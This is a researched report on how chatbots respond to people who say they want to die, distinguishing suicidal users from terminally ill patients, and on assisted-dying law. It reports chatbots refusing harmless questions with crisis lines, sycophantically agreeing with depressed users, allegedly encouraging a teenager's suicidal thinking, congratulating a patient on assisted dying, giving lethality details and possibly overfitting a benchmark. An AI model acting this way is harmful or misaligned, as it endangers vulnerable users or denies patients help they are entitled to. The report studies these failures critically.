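Consent is a firmer basis because it explains why the doctor must stop treatment even if he thinks Helen is wrong, and why her right to refuse does not entitle her to his help in dying. In *Karsai v Hungary* (2024), the applicant argued that allowing refusal but not assisted dying was discriminatory, because only patients who depend on treatment can hasten death by refusing it. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument. It tied refusal to the right to informed consent and accepted that assisted dying may carry further risks of abuse. These reasons justify different duties for doctors, but they do not help a patient who is suffering just as much and has no treatment to refuse.

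The distinction is a weaker guide to the patient's state of mind. A person can refuse treatment because she is depressed or suicidal, or because a relative has worn her down. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a man with a serious respiratory illness kept refusing treatment and died. He had shown signs of mental disorder, but his doctors had taken his refusals at face value. The European Court held that they should have established whether the refusals were valid. So if Helen refuses a breathing tube, her doctor still has to check that she understands the choice and is making it freely.

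### One sentence from three people

Suppose three people each type "I don't want to go on" to a chatbot. Helen is in a hospice. She has told her nurse and daughter for months that she wants no more hospital treatment, and she is not thinking of ending her life. Tom is physically healthy and has had suicidal thoughts since yesterday. Ruth has terminal cancer and had been at peace with her hospice care, but this week she became severely depressed and began to think about suicide.

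| Fact | Helen | Tom | Ruth | What a chatbot can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal illness | Yes | No | Yes | Only what the person types, unless it has access to medical records |
| How long the wish has lasted | Months | One day | A few days | Whether earlier messages from the account were similar, if it has kept them |
| Depression | No | Not known | Yes | Possible signs, but not a diagnosis |
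| Thoughts of suicide | No | Yes | Yes | The person's answer, but not whether a "no" is true |
| Someone nearby | A night nurse | Nobody | A sister asleep in the next room | Only what the person types |

The diagnosis is the most noticeable difference between Helen and Tom, but it does not distinguish Helen from Ruth. If a chatbot treated every message from a hospice patient as a question about end-of-life care, it would fail Ruth. It would also fail Tom if he said, truthfully or not, that he was terminally ill. If it answered every mention of dying with a crisis number and ended the conversation, Helen might conclude that she could not talk about her own death.

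A system inside a hospital would have more information. *Death wishes and explicit requests for euthanasia in a palliative care hospital* (Guirimand, Dubois and colleagues, 2014) sorted staff notes from an 81-bed hospital in Paris into requests for euthanasia, suicidal thoughts and other wishes to die. Software might learn to sort notes in a similar way. But it would depend on nurses and doctors who had talked with the patients and written down what they heard, and the notes would not show any change in a patient since the last entry.

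A good first response therefore cannot depend on knowing who is writing. It would acknowledge what the person has said, ask what she does not want to go on with, and ask directly whether she is thinking about ending her life and whether she is safe right now. It would also offer a way to reach someone immediately, such as a hospice's night nurse or a crisis line (988 in the United States and Canada). Clinicians start in a similar way. Kremeike, Frerich and colleagues developed a semi-structured approach to these conversations in *The desire to die in palliative care* (2020). Some health professionals worry that raising the subject could do harm, while others expect talking about it to reduce depressive symptoms.

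Helen may find the question about suicide unnecessary, but she can say no and explain that she is tired of hospitals. Leaving it out could do Tom or Ruth far more harm than asking it would do her. None of the three has asked about assisted dying, so the first response should not mention it. That response also should not discourage Helen from refusing treatment.

After that, the chatbot can respond to each person differently. It can help Helen write down what she wants to tell her nurse in the morning. It should encourage Tom to contact someone who can stay with him and to call a crisis line, or the emergency services if he is in immediate danger. Ruth needs the same urgent help, and her hospice team needs to know tonight that something has changed. The team can check for worsening pain or breathlessness and arrange treatment for her depression, while her sister keeps her company.

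## How chatbots respond to people who say they want to die

OpenAI and Anthropic want ChatGPT and Claude to respond to someone like Tom much as a clinician would at first, by acknowledging his distress, refusing anything that could help him harm himself, and directing him to people who can keep him safe. The leading chatbots usually do this when given a single plainly worded message. They do worse when the danger emerges over a long conversation, and their developers' rules about suicide suit Tom much better than Helen.

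### From written rules to a phone call

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and ranks the rules by authority. Nobody can override a root rule, but app developers and users can change many of the others. In the October 2025 edition, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, while the advice on supporting people in distress is a default that users can change. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

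The developer then trains the model to follow the rules. In a December 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic says it rewards Claude during training for appropriate answers, which it judges partly by people's preferences and partly by its own view of the character Claude should have. On its website, Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation.

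A classifier, a smaller model separate from Claude, scans the conversation for signs of risk, including in fiction about suicide. When it finds them, the website shows a banner offering a trained person to chat with, a helpline (such as 988 in the US and Canada, or Samaritans in the UK) or other local services. Claude can still answer, so if the classifier flags Helen's conversation by mistake, she sees a number she doesn't need and still gets her answer. Google was stricter with Gemini as of February 2026, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the non-profit Partnership on AI. If a message seemed likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini gave crisis resources and did not continue the conversation.

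All these layers can work as designed without anyone else learning that the user is in danger. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that the chatbot had encouraged Sophie to get professional help. Sophie did not tell her therapist about the suicidal thoughts she shared with ChatGPT. Reiley thought the chatbot had made it easier for her daughter to hide how bad things were from people who could have intervened.

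In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly with human support or reported them to the police. OpenAI had said the previous August that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name one friend, relative or carer, according to its Japanese announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). If automated systems and trained reviewers find that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, OpenAI may notify the contact. Parents whose accounts were linked to their teenagers' accounts could already get such alerts.

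Ruth could name her sister, who might then wake up and go to her. But the feature is optional, and people who are hiding suicidal thoughts from their families may never turn it on. It could also cause false alarms. If Helen named her daughter and then wrote that she wanted no more hospital treatment, a reviewer who knew little about palliative care might frighten the daughter over a decision she and Helen had discussed for months.

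### From refusing to staying in the conversation

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Dataconomy's *New ChatGPT rules target self harm and sexual role play* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use.

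The family's amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI abandoned this approach in May 2024, days before releasing a new model. That month, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of the Spec, which told the chatbot to keep talking and give the user space to feel heard. By October 2025, OpenAI was instructing the chatbot to "never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI's examples of bad replies to a suicidal user include changing the subject, cheerfully reassuring them about all there is to live for, and saying that the chatbot isn't a therapist, then advising them to find one and giving a helpline number.

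There are clinical reasons for the change, though the family believes it kept a vulnerable boy talking to a machine. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off the conversation may abandon someone in crisis, which can itself do harm. They add that a helpline number is no substitute for a safety plan, in which a clinician and patient write down warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. They describe a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, in which four mental health professionals said that a chatbot responding to a person in crisis should acknowledge the risk, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name specific resources and invite the person to keep talking. The six chatbots tested did much of this, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

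A chatbot that keeps talking with Tom helps him if it leads him towards another person, but may harm him if it takes that person's place. If OpenAI's count in the Raine case is right, repeating a referral many times is not enough. An expert Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested thinking of chatbots as "gatekeepers", a suicide prevention term for members of the public who learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them with it. By that standard, a good conversation would end with Tom talking to someone else. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests grade the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether he called anyone.

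OpenAI has since written separate principles for users under 18. Dataconomy reports that the company promised to put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals. Anthropic requires users of its website to be adults and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

### Where assisted dying fits in the rules

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two editions similar, both philosophically and in practice, and found the ranking of rules fundamentally unchanged. He also thinks the contrast with Anthropic may have widened, because OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic's constitution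 for Claude emphasises character and virtue.

That contrast matters most for questions that no rule covers. The self-harm and mental health sections of OpenAI's October 2025 edition do not mention lawful assisted dying, and neither does Anthropic's account of how Claude handles suicide.

Suppose Helen asks ChatGPT whether she would qualify for assisted dying. Under the 2025 edition, the response depends on how the model classifies her question. If it treats it as a legal and medical question, it should give her information without definitive advice and recommend a professional. If it detects a sign of self-harm, the root rule takes priority and she gets a crisis response. OpenAI also tells the model to respond protectively to indirect remarks, such as a user saying that everyone would be better off if they went away for good. That is right for Tom, but Helen might write something similar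 about being a burden to her daughter. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling like a burden among the verbal signs of suicide risk, but it is also one of the most common worries of seriously ill parents.

Where assisted dying is legal, a chatbot could check whether the person is in immediate danger and then answer the question. It could withhold anything that would help someone act outside the legal process.

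Anthropic's choice of advisers may also affect the answer Helen gets. The company is working with IASP, the suicide-prevention association that sees a strong potential overlap between suicide and assisted dying. IASP is gathering experts to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Its expertise is a good reason to consult it about cases like Tom's. For cases like Helen's, Anthropic would do well to also consult palliative care doctors and people who have gone through the assisted-dying process with a relative.

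In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 edition, OpenAI tells its model to consider how a user might see a choice after learning more or thinking longer, but not to treat its prediction of the outcome as a decision the user has already made. The example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. In Helen's case, the model would ask what has led her to think about assisted dying and whether anyone has tried to relieve her breathlessness, then leave the decision to her.

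A chatbot can also fail by being too encouraging. In September 2026 an MP told a parliamentary inquiry that a chatbot had congratulated a terminally ill Australian on considering assisted dying. Every Australian state allows assisted dying, so the person was probably considering a lawful option. Even so, congratulating someone who is still deciding implies that one answer is right, and may make it harder for them to have second thoughts. Firm believers in the right to choose should object to this as much as opponents of assisted dying. The MP's account is second-hand and concerns one person, so it can't show how often this happens. But tests for refusals and dangerous information would miss a reply that only congratulates the patient.

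### What the tests have found

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for models it released in 2025. It tested them without the system prompt to see how they behave when given no extra instructions.

In the simplest test, a model answered single invented messages with no earlier conversation. Some showed clear risk, some were harmless and others were ambiguous. A harder test used longer conversations, in which the model was expected to ask clarifying questions and offer help without being overbearing. The third test used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared with Anthropic. The model had to continue each conversation from the middle, treating an older Claude model's replies as its own. Some of those replies were poor, so the test measured whether the new model could recover from them.

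| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored almost as well as its successors on single messages, but far worse on the other two tests. A company that published only single-message scores would have hidden most of the earlier problem and most of the improvement since.

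Part of the gap may arise because a long conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model responds appropriately to each risky message 98.6% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will handle ten such messages without a mistake about 87% of the time, close to the 86% for Opus 4.5. The same calculation gives 75% for Opus 4.1, which actually scored 56%, so something else was probably going wrong as its conversations went on. The comparison is rough because errors within a conversation are unlikely to be independent and the test conversations may not have contained ten risky messages.

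OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that GPT-5's score on difficult test messages about intent to self-harm rose from 0.874 in the August 2025 version to 0.933 in the October version. A broader mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's changes, suggests that the larger jump came from overfitting, which would mean the model learned to do well on this test without improving as much elsewhere. Human judgments give some support for the improvement, though. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that experts found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

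OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training and safeguards improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm where danger emerged gradually. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39%.

OpenAI did not give the rates, but ChatGPT's rate of intended responses can't exceed 100%, so if it rose by half, it was at most about 67% before. (If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it was at most 50%.) Either way, ChatGPT had failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these cases. OpenAI designed the cases to be challenging, so everyday failure rates are probably much lower. Even a low rate would affect many people. Becker's cites an estimate that 0.07% to 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly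 users have conversations related to mental health emergencies, or 70,000 to 150,000 people for every 100 million users.

Outside testers have found the same difference between short and long conversations. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's safety non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the chatbots handled explicit crisis messages better than before but consistently missed symptoms that emerged gradually. The testers rated the risk of using them for teenagers' mental health support "unacceptable". Developers have since replaced several of the models in these studies, so the exact failure rates are out of date, but the studies still show where newer models might fail.

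### Why protection can weaken as a conversation goes on

A safeguard that checks one message at a time can miss a pattern. Ruth might write on Monday that she has stopped sleeping, on Wednesday that her sister would cope without her, and on Friday that she has been giving her things away. Any one of these messages could come from a patient calmly preparing for death, but all three together, along with a recent change in her mood, should worry anyone who reads them.

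A model also tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, so one careless reply makes another more likely. Anthropic compares correcting this to steering a ship that is already moving. A long conversation can also exceed the amount of text a model can process. ChatGPT then drops part of the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what is missing. If Tom disclosed his suicidal thoughts early on, ChatGPT could drop that disclosure. Some users also gradually get a model to stop following its rules.

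Sycophancy makes these problems worse. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to give the kind of answers people prefer. Because people often like agreement, the chatbot learns to agree, even with someone whose view of herself is a symptom of depression. If Ruth writes that her family would be relieved if she died, a sycophantic reply might treat this as a reasonable conclusion. A skilled clinician would accept that her pain is real but ask why she thinks her family feels that way.

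Anthropic measures sycophancy by having one AI model play a user over dozens of exchanges and another grade the replies. People check some of the grades. Its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. They did much worse when they had to correct a conversation already under way. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of older conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37%. Anthropic did not choose these conversations for having bad earlier replies, so some may have needed little correction. It also sees a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy, because it trained Haiku to push back more and found that this could feel excessive.

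How much a chatbot should question a dying patient's decision depends on the person. If Helen has spent months deciding that she wants no more hospital treatment, continued questioning only wears her down. If Ruth writes that she wants the same after a few days of severe depression, the chatbot should not simply agree.

Chatbots can also respond less warmly as the danger grows. In 2025, Judd and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that it became less likely to invite users to keep talking as they gave more signs of suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz note that this is contrary to good clinical practice. A person who has just managed to say they want to die might take it as rejection.

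To help ChatGPT recognize scattered warning signs, OpenAI uses safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A separate model writes the notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern for someone like Helen, because if a note wrongly recorded her refusal of treatment as suicidal intent, ChatGPT might treat her next question about a hospice as part of a crisis. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes, but conversations about dying are a harder test.

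### When a practical question gets a crisis line

Suppose Helen asks whether palliative sedation would leave her able to talk to her daughter. If the chatbot replies only that she is not alone and should call the 988 crisis line, it has refused a question it should have answered. The counsellor probably couldn't explain sedation, and Helen may conclude that chatbots won't discuss death. She could ask her nurse in the morning, but a patient without a nurse might give up.

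In Anthropic's single-message tests, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused only 0.075% of harmless requests. But these requests were on topics such as suicide prevention research, and a researcher's question is much easier to recognise as harmless than one from a patient who says she is dying and can't go on like this. A model that gave Helen three paragraphs of crisis advice before answering her question would also not count as refusing.

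A 2025 RAND study is more informative because it looked for both risky answers and unnecessary refusals. McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide by risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The chatbots mostly responded as the clinicians would want to questions at the extremes of risk, but were inconsistent in between. They also left some harmless questions unanswered. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Gemini would not give the number of suicides in the United States each year, and ChatGPT would not recommend online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer questions about lethality directly.

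ChatGPT therefore withheld safe help and also gave dangerous information. Making it more cautious about everything would have reduced the dangerous answers but caused it to refuse more harmless questions. It needed to judge better which questions were dangerous, and, as with capacity tests, only separate scores for the two kinds of error can show whether a model does this well. Anthropic tests longer conversations for both over-refusing and over-sharing but combines the results in one score, so the 14% of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 fell short could include dangerous replies, overbearing ones or both.

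None of these tests focused on people who are dying. A better test would give a chatbot similar questions from people in different circumstances, as in this example.

| Situation | The chatbot fails to protect the person if it | The chatbot over-refuses if it |
|---|---|---|
| Helen, who is not suicidal, asks whether she could still talk under sedation | Ignores a later message that she has begun to think about suicide | Gives her only a crisis number |
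| Ruth asks the same question after writing that she is thinking about suicide | Explains sedation and ignores her earlier message | Arranges urgent help but never returns to her question |
| Tom asks whether he would qualify for assisted dying | Lists the criteria without asking whether he is safe | Gives him a number and will not talk further |

Palliative care clinicians and suicide-prevention specialists could grade the replies together, and people with terminal illnesses could judge whether the replies were useful. The graders would probably disagree about some replies. Publishing those disagreements would be more informative than publishing an average score, because developers could see where the rules need more thought.

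Missing the danger Ruth is in is worse than giving Helen a helpline number she doesn't need, so a developer should accept some unnecessary crisis messages. A chatbot can ask Helen whether she is safe and show her the helpline while still answering her question. It can explain that sedation can be light or deep, and that she should ask her care team how alert she is likely to be.

### What developers have not agreed

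In March 2026, the Partnership on AI held a two-day workshop on suicide prevention at OpenAI's offices in New York. More than 50 people attended, including clinicians, researchers, people who had been suicidal, and staff from AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for this meeting and lightly revised it afterwards.

Researchers found that most companies agree on giving people crisis resources. But the industry has not agreed on how to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-harm, how to respond appropriately, or when and how to bring in human help. It also lacks a shared view of how to make safeguards work across long conversations, how to measure whether they work over time, and how to protect users' privacy when reporting the results. Each company works on these problems largely alone, partly because legal worries and competition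 discourage it from sharing what it knows.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to test their own systems by their own standards. For example, nobody can tell from Anthropic's 86% and OpenAI's 50% improvement which chatbot would be safer for Tom, because each company wrote its own scenarios and decided what counted as a good reply. Participants wanted a shared benchmark, and some suggested that a trusted third party could store sensitive conversations for researchers to study.

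They also considered the "warm handoff" largely unsolved. In a clinic, this means the person treating a patient personally connects her with the next service, so she doesn't have to start again with a stranger. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced two months after the workshop, partly addresses this by alerting someone the user knows. For Ruth, the best person to reach would be the hospice's night nurse, who knows her illness and can come to her room. A public chatbot would need to know which hospice is looking after her and have her permission before calling it.

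Lawful assisted dying complicates several of the unsettled questions, though it is not listed among them. A shared standard would have to account for where the user lives, because a request that begins a legal process in one place may have no legal route in another. Chatbots already choose helplines by country, and could choose the official guide to assisted dying in the same way.

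## What the law permits and who answers for a death

A chatbot that adjusts its answers to the user's location faces conflicting laws. New York treats assisted dying as a medical service, while in England anyone who helps with it risks prison. Where assisted dying is lawful, the statutes differ on who qualifies, who must assess the patient and who may raise the subject. They contain almost nothing about AI, so its role depends on how courts and regulators apply rules meant for people.

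### Who qualifies and who must assess

| Place | Who qualifies | Who assesses | In person? | Who may raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Resident adults with six months or less to live | Two physicians, plus a psychiatrist, psychologist or neurologist | First evaluation, barring extraordinary hardship | Only the patient may make the request |
| Illinois | Resident adults with six months or less to live | Two physicians, plus a mental health professional if they doubt capacity | Unclear whether video is enough | Only the patient may make the request |
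| Canada | Adults with an incurable condition, advanced decline and intolerable suffering, even if not near death | Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners | The Criminal Code does not require it | Health professionals may give information |
| Alberta, once its Act is in force | As in the rest of Canada, but only if death is foreseeable within 12 months | Two approved doctors or nurse practitioners | The Act does not require it | Health professionals may give information only if the patient asks |
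| Queensland | Adults with intolerable suffering who are expected to die within 12 months | Two doctors | Federal law limits the use of video | Doctors and nurse practitioners, if they also explain treatment and palliative care |
| Netherlands | Patients with unbearable suffering and no reasonable alternative, even if not near death | The patient's doctor and an independent one | The independent doctor must see the patient | No statutory ban on doctors raising it |
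| Switzerland | No eligibility statute, but the person needs capacity | The prescribing doctor | The doctor must examine the person | No federal rule |

New York's assisted dying law took effect on 5 August 2026. It is the first in the United States to require a mental health evaluation for every applicant, according to *Medical Aid in Dying in New York* (McArdle, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026). Illinois's law took effect on 12 September. In both states only the patient can request assisted dying, but this rule does not stop a doctor from mentioning it.

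Nobody qualifies for assisted dying in England and Wales. The House of Commons rejected the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, though MPs had passed an almost identical bill the year before, according to The Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). One opponent, the cancer surgeon Zubir Ahmed, told MPs that he is wrong about six-month prognoses as often as he is right.

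Canada's assisted dying law excludes people whose only condition is a mental illness, but that exclusion is due to expire on 17 March 2027. The Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying's *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder*, a report by MPs and senators, recommended in June 2026 that the exclusion continue indefinitely. The government introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October to do this. MPs voted 225 to 89 in November to send the bill to committee, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). If both houses do not pass it by the deadline, people with a mental illness alone will become eligible, as The Canadian Press' *Canada Bill Would Ban MAID for Mental Illness, Allow Advance Requests* (2026) explains.

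The bill would also let people with conditions such as dementia request assisted dying before they lose capacity. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), this would apply only in provinces and territories that pass their own laws for it. Quebec has accepted advance requests since October 2024 and has registered more than 1,600. But Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) states that a doctor who acts on one still commits an offence under the federal Criminal Code. A chatbot that relied only on Quebec's law could tell a patient that she may register a request without mentioning that her doctor would commit a federal offence by acting on it.

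### What a named doctor can hand to a machine

All the statutes in the table that require an assessment assign it to licensed people, so software cannot make the legal decision. In New York, for example, it cannot be one of the two required physicians because it has no licence for the state to revoke. But none of these laws expressly stops a physician from consulting software, which could then influence the decision.

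The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Safeguards for Last Resort Termination of Life Act* (2026), introduced as Bill 18, requires a practitioner to make a reasonable effort to review the patient's health information and contact her usual doctor or nurse practitioner before giving an opinion. That leaves room for a language model to summarise thousands of pages of records. If the summary left out a suicidal crisis from the previous month, a tribunal would have to decide whether reading only the summary was a reasonable effort. A practitioner who neglects the review must take remedial training after a first finding, whereas one who provides an assisted death without the two required opinions loses their licence.

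In Canada, the Criminal Code protects a practitioner who had a reasonable but mistaken belief about a fact such as the patient's capacity. A doctor who relied on a well-tested tool and also questioned the patient might have this defence. A belief based on an avatar like Nitschke's, which no independent party has validated, would be much harder to call reasonable.

Software could also weaken the rule that two people must assess the patient. Suppose that each of two doctors would wrongly find capacity in 10% of patients who lack it. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only 1% of these patients. If both simply accepted the result of one program with the same error rate, both would be wrong about 10%, because the second assessment would add no independent check. A hospital could reduce this risk by having each doctor record an opinion before seeing the program's result.

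Some legal tests are harder to delegate to AI than others. A model can help with a six-month prognosis because it is a prediction. Dutch law, however, requires the doctor and the patient to conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative. Software could list treatments the patient has not had, but it could not take the doctor's place in reaching that conclusion. Jim van Os, a Dutch psychiatrist, told the Canadian committee that this requirement makes assisted dying a last resort in the Netherlands, while a doctor in Canada cannot insist that a patient try other options first.

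Under the Canadian Psychiatric Association's March 2026 guidance, as the committee describes it, the assessor must also decide whether the request comes from acute distress, a psychiatric symptom or a reasoned wish, and must not assess anyone in an acute suicidal crisis. The committee's witnesses disagreed about whether clinicians can make this distinction reliably. An AI summary of the patient's earlier messages might help them, but under the guidance the assessor should still explore her history and reasons.

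Rules that require an in-person evaluation at least ensure that someone sees the patient. New York's rule applies to the first physician's evaluation, and McArdle and colleagues say the state has not yet decided whether the mental health evaluation may take place by video.

### If doctors may not raise it, may a chatbot?

Alberta's Act bars health professionals from giving a patient information about assisted dying unless she asks for it on her own initiative. The rule covers members of regulated professions, which a chatbot is not, so on a literal reading the chatbot on Helen's phone could bring up assisted dying with her even though her doctor in Calgary could not.

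Even if such a rule does not apply to chatbots, one reason for it does. Patients may hear a doctor's mention of assisted dying as advice, or as a sign that the doctor has given up on them. A chatbot does not have a doctor's standing, but Helen may have confided in it every night for months, and it can mention the subject to far more people than any doctor can.

A hospital's own chatbot is different. If a nurse hands Helen a tablet that the hospital has set up to list assisted dying among her options, the nurse is arguably giving her that information. The Act also forbids health professionals to publicly display information about assisted dying in a health facility, or to let others do so. A cautious Alberta hospital would set its software to mention assisted dying only if the patient asks about it first.

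Another part of the Act could send patients to a public chatbot. A practitioner who refuses to take part must direct the patient to a resource that they reasonably believe would give accurate information about all the patient's medical options. The Act does not require this resource to be a person. A doctor who is not allowed to bring up assisted dying might therefore refer a patient to a chatbot that has no restrictions on what it says about the subject.

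Queensland's rule is a better model for chatbots. It lets doctors and nurse practitioners raise assisted dying only if they explain the patient's treatment and palliative care options, and their likely outcomes, at the same time. Other health workers can discuss it if the patient asks. A company could voluntarily adopt a similar rule, so that its chatbot explained the alternatives whenever it answered a question about assisted dying and did not raise the subject itself.

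### One question from New York and Manchester

Suppose Helen types, "I have severe lung disease. Could I get an assisted death?" In either city, a good chatbot would first check that she is safe. If she is, the correct answer depends on which city she is in.

If Helen lives in New York, the chatbot can tell her that she would qualify only if doctors expected her to die within six months, she had the capacity to make the decision, and she could take the medication herself. She would have to sign a written request before two witnesses who are not her relatives and would gain nothing from her death. She would also have to make an oral request, which her doctor would have to record and keep in her medical file. Her doctor would have to explain palliative care and hospice, and she could change her mind at any point. A doctor who objects does not have to take part, but must refer or transfer her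 to a willing one if she asks.

If Helen lives in Manchester, the chatbot should tell her that assisted dying is illegal in England and that anyone who helped her could be prosecuted. It should add that she can refuse a breathing machine, put that refusal in a binding document and ask for palliative care now. A vague answer could lead her daughter to commit a crime by trying to help, so the chatbot should be clear about the law even though some people would find its answer cruel.

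She might then ask about Switzerland. A chatbot can explain, as newspapers do, that Swiss law differs. Helping her plan the journey is riskier because English law can treat practical help as assisting suicide even if the death happens abroad. The chatbot could suggest that she talk to her palliative care team about what she fears, and that her family get legal advice before doing anything.

The user's location does not always determine which law applies. New York requires residency, so a patient from Pennsylvania in a Manhattan hospital would not qualify, even though her phone would show a New York location. The chatbot needs to ask where she lives. It also needs to give the date of the law it relies on, because an answer about Canada written in December 2026 could be wrong by April 2027.

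### When an answer could be a crime

In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offence to do something that is capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide and is intended to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, and the offence applies even if nobody dies. Canada also punishes counselling or aiding suicide with up to 14 years in prison, except where its assisted dying exemptions apply. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide.

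A chatbot's reply could have the effect these laws are meant to prevent, but it would be difficult to prove that its maker intended that effect. The law does not recognise a chatbot as a person with intentions, so prosecutors would usually have to show that somebody responsible for the company's conduct intended to encourage or assist suicide. A company that knows a few replies in a million will be dangerous may have been careless, but it does not necessarily intend the harm. Prosecutors would have a stronger case for intent if managers had seen that a product was encouraging suicide and deliberately kept that behaviour. English prosecutors could also consider corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of a duty of care but not an intention to cause death.

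In the United States, free speech law narrows these offences further. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had urged strangers online to end their lives. It struck down the state's ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide but upheld the ban on "assisting", which can include speech. By that reasoning, a company would face more legal risk for a reply that gave practical help than for one that expressed approval, though either could harm a person in crisis.

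Whether any of this applies to assisted dying depends on whether the law treats it as suicide. Under California's assisted-dying statute, acts that comply with it do not count as suicide for any legal purpose. Queensland's statute has a similar provision, but Australian federal law makes it a crime to use phone or internet services to counsel or incite suicide. In 2023, the Federal Court ruled in a case brought by the Melbourne doctor Nick Carr that "suicide" in the federal law includes assisted dying, even where a state permits it. The ruling made it risky for doctors to discuss some parts of the process by phone, email or video.

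A chatbot reaches every user through the internet, so the ruling matters more for AI than for doctors. Explaining who is eligible in Queensland is different from inciting anyone, and a company could reasonably give that information. Encouraging a patient to go ahead, as one chatbot reportedly did when it congratulated a terminally ill Australian, would come closer to what the law forbids, though proving the company's intent would still be difficult.

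Canada is more permissive about information. Its Criminal Code makes clear that health professionals commit no offence by telling someone about lawful assisted dying. The provision doesn't mention software companies, but it exists to remove doubt, and neutral information about a lawful service was probably never a crime. A company would have a weaker argument if its chatbot recommended assisted dying or helped someone avoid the safeguards.

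### What chatbot laws require

Many US states have turned to regulation instead of criminal law. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states during 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Two earlier laws set the pattern. New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol that prevents their companion chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm.

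Most of the newer proposals combine these duties with notices that the user is talking to a machine, referrals to crisis services and safety reports. They also often bar chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. Congress had not passed an equivalent law when JCOTS wrote in August, although the House had approved a bill that would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources.

The state laws do not always make clear which chatbots they cover. Many apply to "companion" products and have long lists of exemptions, which JCOTS warns may exclude mainstream chatbots. Yet someone can become as attached to ChatGPT as to a product sold for companionship. JCOTS therefore recommends that Virginia regulate any chatbot capable of such conversations. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are also vague, and most states have no technical agency to clarify them.

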